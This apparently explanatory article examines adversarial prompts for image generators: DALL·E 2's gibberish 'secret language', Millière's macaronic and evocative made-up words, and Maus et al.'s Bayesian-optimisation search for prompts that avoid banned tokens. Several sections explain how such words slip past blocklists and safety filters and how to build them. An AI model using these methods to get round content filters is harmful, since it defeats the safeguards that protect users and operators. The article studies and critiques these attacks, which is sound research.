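Aaron Snoswell, of Queensland University of Technology, raised further doubts in *Do AI systems really have their own secret language*, an article from The Conversation that ScienceAlert (2022) republished. Few people had access to DALL·E 2 at the time, and they chose which pictures to share, so readers saw a favourable selection. The model also cannot reject a prompt as meaningless, so it always draws something. Unlike words in a real language, the gibberish words did not necessarily combine into coherent scenes. This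 last point directly contradicts step 4, though Snoswell gave no counts either.

Others were interested in why the claim spread so easily. Rachael Tatman, who teaches language technology, found the paper a useful illustration of how readily people see things as language. Shoemaker places the episode in a series of claims about AI languages, including those about Google Translate and the Facebook negotiation chatbots of 2017. He observes that the later claims focused on examples a person could read. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" fits this pattern because it looks like a Latin name.

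### Swifts, weavers and "Apoploe"

The resemblance to Latin may help explain the birds. Millière noted that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" shares initial tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of the swift and weaver families. The DeepLearning.AI summary suggests that "apoploe" may split into apo + plo + e, in which case the first two pieces match the starts of those names. If CLIP's training captions often paired such names with photographs of birds, the fragments could push the embedding towards birds even in a word that never appeared in a caption. Millière described this as a possible and perhaps partial cause, and added that the phrase "hidden vocabulary" may be misleading.

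This explanation gives a reason why the string produces birds in particular, why it does so reliably, and why most other gibberish from the pictures does not work, since most of it would contain no such fragments. It may also explain why the spelling of the ending seems not to matter much. On his page about the paper, Daras once writes "vesrreaitars" instead of "vesrreaitais" and reports birds for that version too. This could be a typo, but if both spellings work, the fragments at the start probably affect the image more than the last few letters do.

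Snoswell thought that tokens could not fully explain the gibberish, partly because removing single characters from it appeared to spoil the pictures in specific ways. That observation fits the token explanation better than he allowed, because deleting one letter can change the split on both sides of the gap and remove a fragment that mattered. The small tokenizer built earlier from "bird", "birch", "branch" and "ranch" splits "birranch" into bir + ran + ch·. Without one of the two r's, "biranch" becomes bir + a + n + ch·, which no longer contains the piece "ran".

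Millière's explanation is open to doubt because he found the two bird families after he knew that the string produced birds, and zoology has many names to choose from. Apogonidae, the cardinalfishes, also starts with "apo", and Plotosidae, the eeltail catfishes, with "plo". If the string had produced fish, these names could have explained it equally well, provided the tokenizer splits them in the same places. Explaining why it produced birds instead would require evidence that the fragments occur more often in captions of birds than in captions of fish, or that CLIP embeds them closer to birds.

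It also does not account for the second word, "vesrreaitais", or for "Vicootes" and the vegetables, and it does not explain why DALL·E 2 wrote pieces of bird names under two farmers. That may have been an accident, but the fragments alone cannot show whether it was.

Rapha Gontijo Lopes, a research scientist at Google Brain, started with a subject and made up words for it. He used the names of two groups of fish, Actinopterygii and Placodermi, to create the prompt "placoactin knunfidg". DALL·E 2 consistently drew fish, and he concluded that the secret language was "mostly tokenizer effects". This is better evidence than a match found afterwards, because he chose the subject before he saw the pictures. But it is only one prompt, and "knunfidg" has no obvious source in either name. He reported no comparison to show whether "placoactin" alone draws fish or whether "knunfidg" contributes anything.

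### An experiment that would test it

A proper control would change one part of the string at a time and compare the results:

| Test string | What stays the same | Expected result if the fragments are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Apoploe vesrreaitais" | Everything | Birds |
| "Apoploe" with a new second word | The fragments apo and plo | Birds, about as often |
| A new first word with "vesrreaitais" | The second word | Far fewer birds |
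| A word built from the openings of two lizard family names | The recipe, with other fragments | Lizards |
| Random fragments | The number of tokens | No consistent subject |

Each row except the first needs several dozen strings, since any single string could produce birds by chance, and the experimenter should fix the number of images per string in advance. The judges who label the pictures should not know which row each picture came from. If the second and third rows both give birds, both words contribute. If the last row also gives many birds, then birds are a common result for gibberish of this kind and the family names explain little.

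Even a clear result here would not show whether DALL·E 2 writes in a vocabulary of its own. That requires a separate test of step 3. An experimenter could collect 50 strings from pictures of people talking about birds and 50 from pictures of people talking about boats. Someone who hasn't seen the prompts would transcribe them and discard recognisable misspellings, such as "waeles" for "whales". DALL·E 2 would then draw each string, and a judge would guess from the pictures whether the string came from a bird or a boat conversation. Guessing at random would give about 50 correct answers in 100, and 60 or more only about 3% of the time. A score well above that would be evidence for Daras and Dimakis's claim. A score around 50 would leave no evidence of a link between the writing and the scene, even if one string reliably produced birds.

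### The authors' position and later tests

Daras and Dimakis did not withdraw the claim. They presented the paper at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference later in 2022, under the same title and with an abstract that still reports a hidden vocabulary. They hedge in the abstract, writing that DALL·E 2 "seems" to have such a vocabulary and that the bug string means bugs "(sometimes)". Daras is less guarded on his page about the paper, where he calls the result the discovery of "the DALLE-2 language". He also writes there that the bird string means "something that flies" to the model, which is broader than "birds" and therefore easier for a set of pictures to match.

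They also made a narrower claim, which Analytics India Magazine quotes: "Absurd prompts that consistently generate images challenge our confidence in these big generative models." This claim depends only on step 2, and Hilton's retest of the bird string supports it.

Later work has not really repeated the experiment. *Investigating the Existence of "Secret Language" in Language Models* (2023) borrows the idea of a hidden vocabulary and looks for absurd inputs that five models, including CLIP, treat as meaningful. It finds them with a gradient-based search, which requires access to the model's internals, and tests the models on language benchmarks. The strings don't come from an image generator, so the results have no direct bearing on step 3. A short post from Weaviate, a database company, about the Daras and Dimakis paper is closer to the original experiment. Its writer says the trick also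 worked on DALL·E 3 and gives the example of "cagama gur gerano" for a fantasy creature. This is very weak evidence, because the post offers one anecdote without any counts, and almost any odd animal could pass for a fantasy creature.

### What remains of the security argument

Daras and Dimakis's warning about text filters holds even if DALL·E 2 has no hidden vocabulary. A blocklist of every English bird name would let "Apoploe vesrreaitais" through, and DALL·E 2 would still draw birds, whether the model invented the string or a few fragments of Latin in it happen to suggest birds. An image filter would still block the birds, and a prompt filter that shares the generator's text encoder might too.

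The vocabulary claim would matter more for how an attacker finds such strings. If DALL·E 2 had its own word for every subject, anyone could find that word by requesting a picture with the right text in it. But an obvious request, such as "the word birds written in 10 languages", contains the forbidden word, so the blocklist would reject it. An attacker would have to get the string from a scene with an innocent description, as happened with the farmers, or from another model without a filter, and hope that it also worked on the target.

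Without the vocabulary, even that approach is mostly guesswork. Daras and Dimakis found one robust string after much experimentation, and they had not set out to find one for birds. Millière concluded that the method did not pose a particularly concerning risk of misuse, because most of the gibberish in DALL·E 2's pictures isn't reliably associated with anything. He thought strings deliberately built from pieces of real words in several languages were a more serious problem.

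## Made-up words assembled from several languages

Daras and Dimakis relied on DALL·E 2 generating text that happened to work as a prompt. Two months later, in August 2022, Millière, a philosopher then at Columbia University, described two ways to create nonce words (invented words with no established meaning) for a subject chosen in advance. Macaronic prompting joins parts of the words for the same thing in several languages. Evocative prompting uses a nonce word that only resembles a class of real words, such as the Latin names of species.

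### Four words for birds

"Macaronic" traditionally describes text that mixes languages. People in multilingual communities also mix languages within a single word, as when some speakers in Pakistan add Urdu suffixes to English nouns. Those speakers want listeners to understand them, whereas Millière wanted words that would be meaningless to people but not to an image generator.

He expected this to work because a generator trained on captions in several languages can learn to associate pieces of German or Spanish words with the right pictures, as it does with pieces of English words.

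His main example takes a piece from each of four words for "birds":

| Language | Word | Piece |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | uccelli | ucc |
| French | oiseaux | oise |
| German | Vögel | gel |
| Spanish | pájaros | jaros |

Together the pieces spell "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL·E 2 drew birds from it.

The tokenizer receives the finished word with nothing to mark where the pieces were joined, so it may split the word in other places. For example, if someone joins "bic" and "hird", the small tokenizer built earlier from "bird", "birch", "branch" and "ranch" merges the c from the first half with the h from the second, producing bi + ch + i + r + d + ·. That tokenizer also marks the ends of words, as CLIP's does. "Gel" is at the end of "Vögel" but in the middle of "uccoisegeljaros", so even if CLIP's vocabulary has a token for a final "gel", the hybrid can't contain it.

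An exact match of tokens may not matter much. Millière also cut the bird words without regard to CLIP's token boundaries, and he reports that the results, "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", worked just as well. The word "oisvogajaro" combines "ois" from French, "vog" from German and "ajaro" from Spanish. Since "ajaro" is most of "pájaros", it might produce birds on its own, but Millière reports no test of the separate pieces.

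Millière lists nine more subjects with a hybrid word for each, from rabbits ("coniglapkaninc") to exasperation ("exaspenttausacion"). An English speaker could probably guess the subject of some of these words, such as "insekafetti" (bugs) and "educbildacion" (education). He also tried blending English words, such as "happy" and "cheerful" into "happeerful", and thought readers would guess the meanings of these blends more often than chance.

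### Invented Latin, medicines and villages

An evocative prompt relies on letter combinations that are common in a certain kind of name, and it need not contain a piece of any real word. Millière gave three invented species names, "ceralineus rabaventis", "rygamera pultris" and "bogirus bogirae", to DALL·E 2 and to DALL·E mini, a smaller open-source generator. He reports that such names reliably produce images of organisms. Liu, Wu and colleagues report in *RIATIG*, a 2023 paper on attacks against image generators, that the pictures for "rygamera pultris" showed fish.

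He found the same kind of effect with invented names for medicines, such as "vacyloraxin", and for places. "Woldenbüchel" produced typical views of a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" produced an old Italian town. "Beaussoncour" produced a historic French town in DALL·E 2, but something like 17th-century French portraits in DALL·E mini.

These made-up words can work even if the generator doesn't understand Latin. Reviriego and Merino-Gómez (2022), in *Text to Image Generation*, translated five simple captions into Latin, including one about elephants walking in muddy water, and gave them to DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Craiyon (formerly DALL·E mini). All three did much worse than with the English captions, and many of the pictures had nothing to do with the text, even though the researchers showed only the best picture of each set for DALL·E 2 and Craiyon. An invented species name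 can therefore work better than a correct Latin sentence, probably because Latin names in captions usually accompany pictures of plants and animals, while few captions contain whole Latin sentences.

With an invented species name, the user gets an image of some organism but can't choose which. Millière gained more control by adding pieces of English words. "Watosus swimensis" produced aquatic animals, "flyosus wingensis" flying insects, and "cutiosus adorablensis" cute mammals. However, a reader can easily guess what these mixed forms mean.

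### Hybrid words in English sentences

Millière also reports "some success" using hybrid words inside English sentences. One of his prompts for DALL·E 2 was "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling, digital art", where the invented words stand for a lizard and a butterfly. A reader can tell from the English grammar that one thing is eating another, but probably not what they are.

This example has the same problem as Daras and Dimakis's birds eating bugs, since a lizard eating something suggests an insect whatever the last word is. A better test is "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber", because a butterfly does not suggest a firefighter. Millière showed sample pictures for both prompts but did not count how often both subjects appeared.

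### The same words in another generator

If hybrid words draw on associations that many models learn from the internet, they should work in more than one generator. DALL·E mini is a reasonable test because it shares little with DALL·E 2 apart from the name. It doesn't use diffusion, its developers trained it on different data, and its tokenizer comes from the language model BART. The developers' account, Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, gives a vocabulary of 50,264 tokens. CLIP's vocabulary is close to that size but may contain different tokens.

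All the words in this table produced the intended subject in DALL·E 2. Where two source words share letters, the division into pieces is only one of several possible:

| Made-up word | Pieces | Intended subject | DALL·E mini drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| insekafetti | inse + kaf + etti | Bugs | Bugs |
| avflugzereo | av + flugz + ereo | Plane | Plane |
| falaiscoglieklippantilado | falai + scoglie + klipp + antilado | Cliff | Cliff |
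| educbildacion | educ + bild + acion | Education | Education |
| maripofarterling | maripo + far + terling | Butterfly | Butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | far + pap + marip + terling | Butterfly | Mushrooms |
| eidelucertlagarzard | eide + lucert + lagar + zard | Lizard | Houses |
| voiscellpajaraux | v + ois + cell + pajar + aux | Birds | Houses |

The successes show that a hybrid word can work in two quite different systems, but the failures are hard to explain. Both butterfly words contain "far" and "terling" and differ mainly in the order of the pieces and the French "pap", yet DALL·E mini drew butterflies from one and mushrooms from the other. Millière concedes that nobody can yet predict which words a given model will respond to.

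He suggests that the two house results might count as successes for evocative prompting, since French-looking words led to French-looking buildings. This reading is generous, because "Eidelucertlagarzard" doesn't look especially French. It also means very few results would count as failures, since the bird word would be a success for macaronic prompting if it produced birds and for evocative prompting if it produced French houses.

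*Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (Saxon and Wang, 2023) describes a pattern that may fit better: a model sometimes produces the same kind of scene for many different words it hasn't learned in a language. DALL·E 2, for instance, drew desert or Mediterranean scenery for the Hebrew word for "eye". DALL·E mini may have a similar default for long words that look vaguely European. A test could prompt it with a few dozen such words that have no hidden subject and count how many also produce houses.

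### Are larger models more susceptible?

Millière found words that worked in DALL·E 2 but failed in DALL·E mini, and no clear cases of the reverse. He conjectured that larger models trained on more data may be more susceptible to such words, because they learn stronger associations between word pieces and pictures across languages. Reviriego and Merino-Gómez report that Craiyon, the later name for DALL·E mini, has 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 million pairs, compared with billions of parameters and several hundred million pairs for DALL·E 2. But the two systems also differ in design, training data and tokenizer, and any of these could explain the failures.

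The pattern might also come from how Millière chose the words. Suppose two generators, A and B, are equally susceptible, and each responds to 60 of the same 100 hybrids, independently of the other. A researcher who develops words on A keeps the 60 that work there. About 36 of those will also work on B and 24 will fail there, while none will fail on A. Starting with B would produce the opposite pattern. Millière seems to have developed most of his words on DALL·E 2, so he would have seen more failures on DALL·E mini even if size made no difference.

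Saxon and Wang's data offer some indirect support for the conjecture. They asked nine generators to draw 193 common nouns in seven languages, making ten pictures per noun in each language. One of their scores measures how closely the pictures for a translated noun resemble those for the English noun, with 100 for identical pictures. DALL·E mini averaged 59 in Spanish and 50 in German. DALL·E Mega, a larger model from the same developers, averaged 65 and 64, so the larger of these two models responded better to foreign words.

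DALL·E 2, the more capable system, lost less of its English score in other languages than DALL·E mini did. It kept 90% in Spanish and 89% in German, while DALL·E mini kept 76% and 64%. DALL·E 2's raw scores of 55 in Spanish and 54 in German look no better than DALL·E mini's, but its pictures vary more even in English, where it scored only 61 against DALL·E mini's 78. Size may not be the reason for the smaller loss, because DALL·E mini's developers trained it mainly on English captions, while DALL·E 2's training data had no language filter. Saxon and Wang also used whole words, and a model that recognises "pájaros" need not recognise "jaros".

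### From sample pictures to success rates

Millière's evidence consists of sample pictures. He says he did not hand-pick the ones for his list of hybrid words, which suggests that those words work consistently. But, as with Daras and Dimakis's strings, outsiders don't know how many other words he tried and dropped. Millière calls the experiments preliminary, and his entry in a university research database lists the paper as unpublished.

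Liu and colleagues later counted successes for his two methods, and for strings of the kind Daras and Dimakis found, as comparisons for an attack of their own. They tried ten prompts per method on each generator:

| Method | DALL·E mini | DALL·E 2 | Imagen (public re-implementation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaronic prompting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Evocative prompting | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
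| Strings read from pictures | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A separate model scored each picture by choosing the best description from a set of 100, of which one was correct and 99 were random. A prompt succeeded if the model chose the correct one. Guessing would succeed once in a hundred tries, so luck can't explain the results for macaronic prompting. The results also fit Millière's view that macaronic prompting is more reliable than using gibberish copied from pictures as prompts.

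The counts are too small to support many other conclusions. The 95% confidence interval for eight successes out of ten runs from about 44% to 97%, and for nine out of ten from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the difference between DALL·E mini and DALL·E 2 could easily be due to chance. A researcher would need to test about 80 words per generator to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%.

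The scoring is also lenient. Most of 99 random descriptions will be about trains, kitchens or other things that look nothing like the target, so a picture of roughly the right kind of thing can easily be scored as a success. Evocative words are also hard to score, because "rygamera pultris" has no correct animal. If an experimenter sees fish in the pictures and then makes "fish" the correct answer, the prompt is almost bound to succeed.

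A controlled test would fix the subjects and the method for building words in advance, and would report the results for every word, including failures. Saxon and Wang's three measures would suit such a test. The self-consistency score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of pictures generated from the same word. The correctness score compares those pictures with pictures for the English word, and the distinctiveness score compares them with pictures for other words in the same language. DALL·E mini's houses show why one measure is not enough. If "voiscellpajaraux" always produces houses, it scores high on self-consistency but low on correctness. If "eidelucertlagarzard" produces the same houses, both words score low on distinctiveness.

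The test would also need words that isolate the effect of mixing languages:

- the longest piece alone, such as "jaros", to see whether the others add anything
- the same pieces in a different order, since order may have mattered for the butterfly words
- a hybrid of pieces from unrelated subjects, such as the Italian for "bird" and the German for "boat"
- the same letters in random order

If "jaros" alone produces as many images of birds as "uccoisegeljaros", the fragments from other languages only disguise the word's meaning. Experimenters could test how well they disguise it by asking people, including speakers of the languages involved, what each word means. Millière assumed that readers would find most of his words cryptic but did not test this. *RT2I-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on image generators, treats effectiveness, transfer between models and stealthiness as separate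 questions, and all three apply to these made-up words.

### Why a blocklist misses these words

"Uccoisegeljaros" won't match any entry on a blocklist, even if the list has the word for "bird" in every language. The developer can add it after seeing it, but the user can build another. If each of the four bird words has five usable pieces, taking one piece from each word and putting them in any order gives 5⁴ × 24 = 15,000 combinations. Only some would produce images of birds, but the developer would have to find and list all of those.

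Searching for forbidden words inside longer words helps little. The hybrid doesn't contain "uccelli", "oiseaux", "Vogel" or "pájaros" in full, so the filter would have to forbid the pieces. Forbidding "oise" would block "tortoise" and "noise", and "gel" would block "angel". The search can also find forbidden words unrelated to the subject. For example, a filter that looks for "bomber" would block "Feuerpompbomber", which produces firefighters.

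Such a search works better against the mixed evocative forms, because "swim" appears in full in "swimensis". This is one reason why Millière judged macaronic prompting the more serious risk. Another is that anyone with a few dictionaries can build a macaronic word for almost any subject and use it in a sentence. Evocative prompting offers no comparable way to target a particular subject, and it works only in areas where names have a recognisable form.

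He deduced that hybrid words could get forbidden subjects past filters, but his published examples don't show this. They all have permitted subjects, which DALL·E 2's filter had no reason to block even in plain English. He also thought that pieces of lesser-known languages could make the words even harder for readers to understand, but generators might not recognise those pieces either. Reviriego and Merino-Gómez found that simple captions in Basque mostly failed in all three generators.

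Later tests confirmed his concern about filters. In January 2026, researchers reported that prompts with macaronic words got past major safety filters up to 100% of the time.

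## Bayesian optimisation over token sequences

Maus and colleagues used a search program to find prompts, whereas Millière built his words by hand from pieces whose meanings he knew. The program compared prompts only by the pictures they produced. It looked for prompts of at most four tokens that would make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a chosen subject, such as a lizard or a violin. The subjects came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into classes. The searches did not involve a safety filter or DALL·E 2.

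Maus and colleagues presented the work in a workshop at the 2023 ICML machine learning conference. The paper has also circulated under the title *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models*.

### From a point in space to a prompt

The researchers count 49,408 tokens in Stable Diffusion's tokenizer, slightly more than the figure in the CLIP paper. That makes 49,408⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possible four-token prompts. A computer testing a thousand prompts a second would need roughly 190 million years to try them all.

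There is also no obvious order in which to try them, since token 5,000 in the list need not resemble token 5,001. Maus and colleagues instead searched the space of token embeddings, where distances can be measured. Each embedding has 768 numbers, so four tokens correspond to a point with 4 × 768 = 3,072 coordinates. A second step turns each point the search visits into a prompt.

They call that step token space projection. If v(t) is the embedding of token t, and e is any vector of 768 numbers, the projection is

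proj(e) = the token t in T_allow for which ‖v(t) − e‖ is smallest

where T_allow is the set of permitted tokens. The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance rather than cosine similarity.

Suppose embeddings had two entries instead of 768, and the permitted tokens were at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). If the search proposes the point (0.8, 0.3), the distances are:

| Token at | Distance from (0.8, 0.3) |
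|---|---|
| (0, 0) | √(0.8² + 0.3²) = √0.73 ≈ 0.85 |
| (1, 0) | √(0.2² + 0.3²) = √0.13 ≈ 0.36 |
| (0, 2) | √(0.8² + 1.7²) = √3.53 ≈ 1.88 |

The projection maps the point to the token at (1, 0). If the rules banned that token, the point would map to the token at (0, 0) instead. A ban therefore changes the projection but not the space the program searches.

The full objective applies the projection to all four vectors. Writing q(e) for the resulting prompt, the task is to

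minimise, over e, (1/n) · [ℓ(R₁) + … + ℓ(Rₙ)], with R₁ to Rₙ drawn from the prompt q(e)

As before, the loss ℓ is low when an image classifier finds the target class probable, and n is five. One round of the search goes as follows:

1. The optimiser proposes a point, which consists of four vectors.
2. The projection replaces each vector with the nearest permitted token.
3. Stable Diffusion draws five pictures from the resulting prompt.
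4. ResNet18, a classifier trained on ImageNet, estimates how probable it is that each picture shows the target, and the program averages the five losses.
5. The optimiser uses the result to choose the next point.

This only requires black-box access to the image generator.

The projection makes the objective hard to minimise. In the two-entry example, moving the point from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.1) leaves the prompt unchanged, but moving it further, to (0.4, 0.1), switches to a different token. The expected loss is therefore flat across each token's neighbourhood and jumps at the borders. Its gradient is zero nearly everywhere, so it would not help the attacker even if it were available. The measured loss also varies from one set of five pictures to the next.

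### Choosing the next point

Maus and colleagues mainly used Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for problems in which each test takes a lot of time or computation. They note that computing the loss for one prompt may take minutes on a large model, even with only five pictures. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of tests needed by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to decide what to test next.

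The model is commonly a Gaussian process. For every untested point it gives a predicted loss and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. Both depend on how far the point is from those already tested. In the simplest case there is one tested point, with a result y and no noise. The prediction for another point at distance d is then

mean = k · y, variance = 1 − k², where k = exp(−d²/2)

Here the scale is such that an average prompt has a loss of 0 and losses typically deviate from it by 1. Say the tested prompt was better than average, with y = −1. The model's predictions for a nearby point and a distant one are:

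| Distance from the tested point | k | Predicted loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.88 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

The nearby point will probably be good too. The model has almost no information about the distant point, so it predicts an average loss with wide uncertainty.

An acquisition function uses these predictions to choose the next point to test. Always picking the lowest predicted loss would keep the search near its first success, while picking the most uncertain point every time would waste tests on bad regions. Thompson sampling is one compromise. It draws a random function that fits the model's predictions and tests the point where that function is lowest. Given only the two points in the table, it would choose the distant one about one time in five.

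This balance fails when there are many distant points. If there were twenty, each independent of the others, at least one would score higher than the nearby point in more than nine draws out of ten. A space with 3,072 dimensions contains far more than twenty such points, so the search would use nearly all its tests in regions where it has no information.

Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, identified this over-exploration as one of two reasons why Bayesian optimisation does badly in high dimensions. The other is that a single global model assumes that the function varies at the same rate everywhere. Their remedy, TuRBO (trust region Bayesian optimisation), is the version that Maus and colleagues used. TuRBO only considers points inside a box, the trust region, centred on the best point found so far. The box grows after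 several improvements in a row and shrinks after a run of failures. Once the box becomes too small, TuRBO discards it and starts a new one. It can also run several boxes at once and test more points in those that look promising.

*Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) gives typical settings for a space in which every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The box starts with sides of 0.8, which double after three improvements in a row, up to a maximum of 1.6. The minimum is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, so a search that never improved would halve the sides seven times, to 0.00625, and then restart. In 3,072 dimensions, halving the sides divides the volume by 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits.

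Token space projection may interfere with this rule. Suppose the best point in the two-entry example is (0.8, 0.3) and the sides of the box have shrunk to 0.2. Every point in the box then maps to the token at (1, 0), so every test repeats the same prompt. Any apparent improvement would come from chance variation in the generated images, and further failures would shrink the box until the search restarted. How often this happened depends on how far apart the real embeddings are relative to the size of the box, and the paper's results don't separate this effect from others.

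TuRBO had worked well on smaller problems. In a simulated robot-pushing task with 14 dimensions, Eriksson and colleagues obtained an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 tests, while an earlier method had a reported median of 8.3 after 30,000. But their largest problem had 200 dimensions, and the prompt search has about fifteen times as many. To help with the extra dimensions, Maus and colleagues used a small neural network that reduces the coordinates in steps to 64 numbers before the Gaussian process compares two points. They also used an approximate Gaussian process because each search could involve thousands of results.

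TuRBO remains in wide use. *Scalable neural network-based blackbox optimization* (2025) calls it state of the art for problems with many dimensions, but *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) argues that it does not resolve the trade-off between local modelling and scalability. Bayesian optimisation of prompts is now also used to attack language models, as in *Chatter Attack* (2026).

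### A random search for comparison

To test whether the modelling helped, Maus and colleagues also ran a much simpler method, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) had developed against image classifiers in *Square Attack*. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square of a picture, within a fixed limit per pixel, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. It then tries another square, using smaller squares as the search continues. On ImageNet classifiers, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best recent competitor.

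A prompt has no pixels, so the version for prompts changes randomly chosen coordinates instead of squares. It selects about a tenth of the 3,072 coordinates and tries several sets of new values for them. If the best set gives a lower loss than the current values, the method keeps it.

Square Attack differs from TuRBO mainly in that it discards unsuccessful tests, so after a thousand failures in a row it has only its current point to work from. TuRBO keeps the failures in its model and can avoid similar points later. But Square Attack has no model that could be wrong, and it runs quickly.

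Square Attack may not have been a strong baseline here. Maus and colleagues say they scaled its steps by the spread of the latest losses, to make large steps less likely near the end of the search. But their printed formula divides by that spread, so the steps get larger as the losses become more alike, which is the opposite of what they intended. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, and others can check this in the published code. If the code had the same mistake, Square Attack's results would understate what random search can do.

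### Results on the three tasks

Maus and colleagues tested the program on the three tasks described earlier. In the first, it could use any tokens. In the second, tokens related to the target were banned. In the third, it had to place permitted tokens in front of a text describing something else, which was "a picture of a dog", "a picture of a mountain" or "a picture of the ocean".

On the first two tasks, each search could test up to 5,000 prompts and stopped early after 1,000 in a row without progress. For prompts that included contrary text, the limits were 10,000 and 3,000. Every search began with 100 random points.

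The researchers used ordinary ImageNet classes, such as "goldfinch", and broader ones, such as "bird" or "lizard", which cover several ordinary classes. The success rates, based on how often ResNet18 ranked the target first in most of the five pictures, were:

| Task | Classes | TuRBO | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens | 400 ordinary | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| Any tokens | 150 broader | 42.0% | 12.7% |
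| Related tokens banned | 12 ordinary | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| Related tokens banned | 20 broader | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Ban plus contrary text | Ordinary | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Ban plus contrary text | Broader | 37.3% | 0.0% |

TuRBO did better than Square Attack in every row. With any tokens allowed, it succeeded on 74 of the 400 ordinary classes, while Square Attack succeeded on 6, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Broader classes were easier because the pictures only had to match one of the ordinary classes within them. For "wolf", pictures of a timber wolf, white wolf, red wolf or coyote all counted.

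Still, 18.5% is low for a task that the program could always have solved with one word, the target's name, since Maus and colleagues chose only classes whose names are single tokens. TuRBO could not identify this solution because it uses the positions of tokens and the resulting losses but not the name of the class.

The class name may also have been a poor solution for many classes. A second measure of success required the program to find a prompt with a lower loss than both the class name and "a picture of a" followed by the name. TuRBO did this for 36.8% of the 400 classes, but met both measures for only 10.5%. In the other 26.3%, or 105 classes, its prompt beat the plain name, but ResNet18 still failed to rank the target first in most pictures. The plain name probably failed for most of those classes too, either because Stable Diffusion drew something else or because ResNet18 didn't recognise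 what it drew. The plain names' success rate would show how much of the difficulty came from these two models, but the paper gives only the rates of the two search methods.

For another 8%, or 32 classes, TuRBO produced the target but did no better than the plain prompts.

### Why the ban appears to help

In the table, TuRBO's success rate on ordinary classes is 18.5% without the ban on related tokens and 58.3% with it. The ban can't make the task easier, though, because every prompt it permits was also available without it.

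The rates differ because they were measured on different classes. Maus and colleagues tested the ban on 12 ordinary classes, chosen at random from those on which a search with any tokens allowed had already succeeded. The ban made the task harder, so they saw little point in repeating searches that had failed without it. The success rate on these 12 classes was therefore 100% without the ban, and it fell to 58.3% (7 out of 12) with it.

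The ban may account for only part of that drop. A search starts at random points and scores noisy pictures, so a second attempt without the ban would probably have failed on some of the 12 classes too. A fair test would run both versions on the same classes, chosen before anyone saw the results. The sample is also small, and 7 successes in 12 classes give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 85%.

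As a rough estimate, TuRBO would succeed on about 11% of all 400 classes with the ban (0.185 × 0.583). This assumes that every class that failed without the ban would also fail with it, and that the others would succeed at the same rate as the 12.

The contrary text cut the success rate on ordinary classes from 58.3% to 25.0%, even though the program could test twice as many prompts. The classes in both tests come from the same selected group, so the 25.0% can be compared with the 58.3% but not with the 18.5%. The percentages fit 9 successes in 36 combinations of an ordinary class and a text, and 22 in 59 for the broader classes, where the researchers left out the pairing of the target "dog" with "a picture of a dog".

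Maus and colleagues limited these tasks to 32 classes because setting up the ban took a lot of computation. They had to find the loss of every token on its own, which means generating about 247,000 images at five per token. But the same images would have worked for every class, because a classifier gives a probability for all the ImageNet classes at once. A larger test should therefore need less computation than their explanation suggests, although the searches would still take time.

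In the published results for the 20 broader classes with related tokens banned, Square Attack has a success rate of 0.0% on the first measure, 70.0% on the second and 10.0% on both together. At least one of these figures is wrong, because any search that succeeds on both measures also succeeds on the first. If the 0.0% is wrong, the true figure must be at least 10%, and 10% would still be far below TuRBO's 60.0%.

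### Lizards from "louisiana argonhilton deta"

The best-known prompt from the task with banned tokens combines "louisiana", "argon", "hilton" and "deta", and it made Stable Diffusion draw lizards. Maus and colleagues show a picture for each token by itself, and ResNet18 classified none of these pictures as a lizard.

The rules banned tokens above the 5% threshold, so the four tokens were almost certain to fail individually. Their success together is more informative, because the rules did not guarantee that any combination would work.

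The published comparison does not show that all four tokens are necessary, because it covers only the single tokens and the full sequence. It leaves out the six pairs and four triples that keep the original order. Perhaps "louisiana" and "deta" would be enough, or "hilton" may contribute nothing. Four extra prompts, each with one token removed, would test whether every token is needed, and trying all 24 orders would show whether order matters. Each version would need a few dozen new pictures.

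Other prompts from the same project are less mysterious. "Pegasus yorkshire wwii taken" in front of "a picture of the ocean" produced aircraft, perhaps because it resembles part of a caption for a wartime photograph. "Fiji players hormoncaine" in front of "a picture of a mountain" produced ballplayers. The word "players" is a strong hint, though it evidently fell below the threshold for a ban. Because the 5% limit applies to each token separately, the program can also combine several weak hints into a strong one. It is harder to explain why adding "turbo lhaff" followed by a tick replaced a mountain with dogs.

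The paper prints the lizard prompt as "louisiana argonhilton deta", with no space between "argon" and "hilton". This is probably because CLIP's tokenizer marks the ends of words, and a piece without that mark joins directly to the next one. Adding a space may send a different token to the text encoder.

A banned token can also reappear when tokens are turned back into text. The small tokenizer built earlier has separate pieces for "bir", "d" and the end mark. A program barred from using the token "bird·" could pick those three pieces, but written out they spell "bird", which the tokenizer would merge back into the banned token. A check should split the finished text into tokens again and compare them with the banned list. The lizard prompt doesn't spell out a hidden "lizard", but a larger study would need to automate this check.

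### One classifier, thousands of pictures

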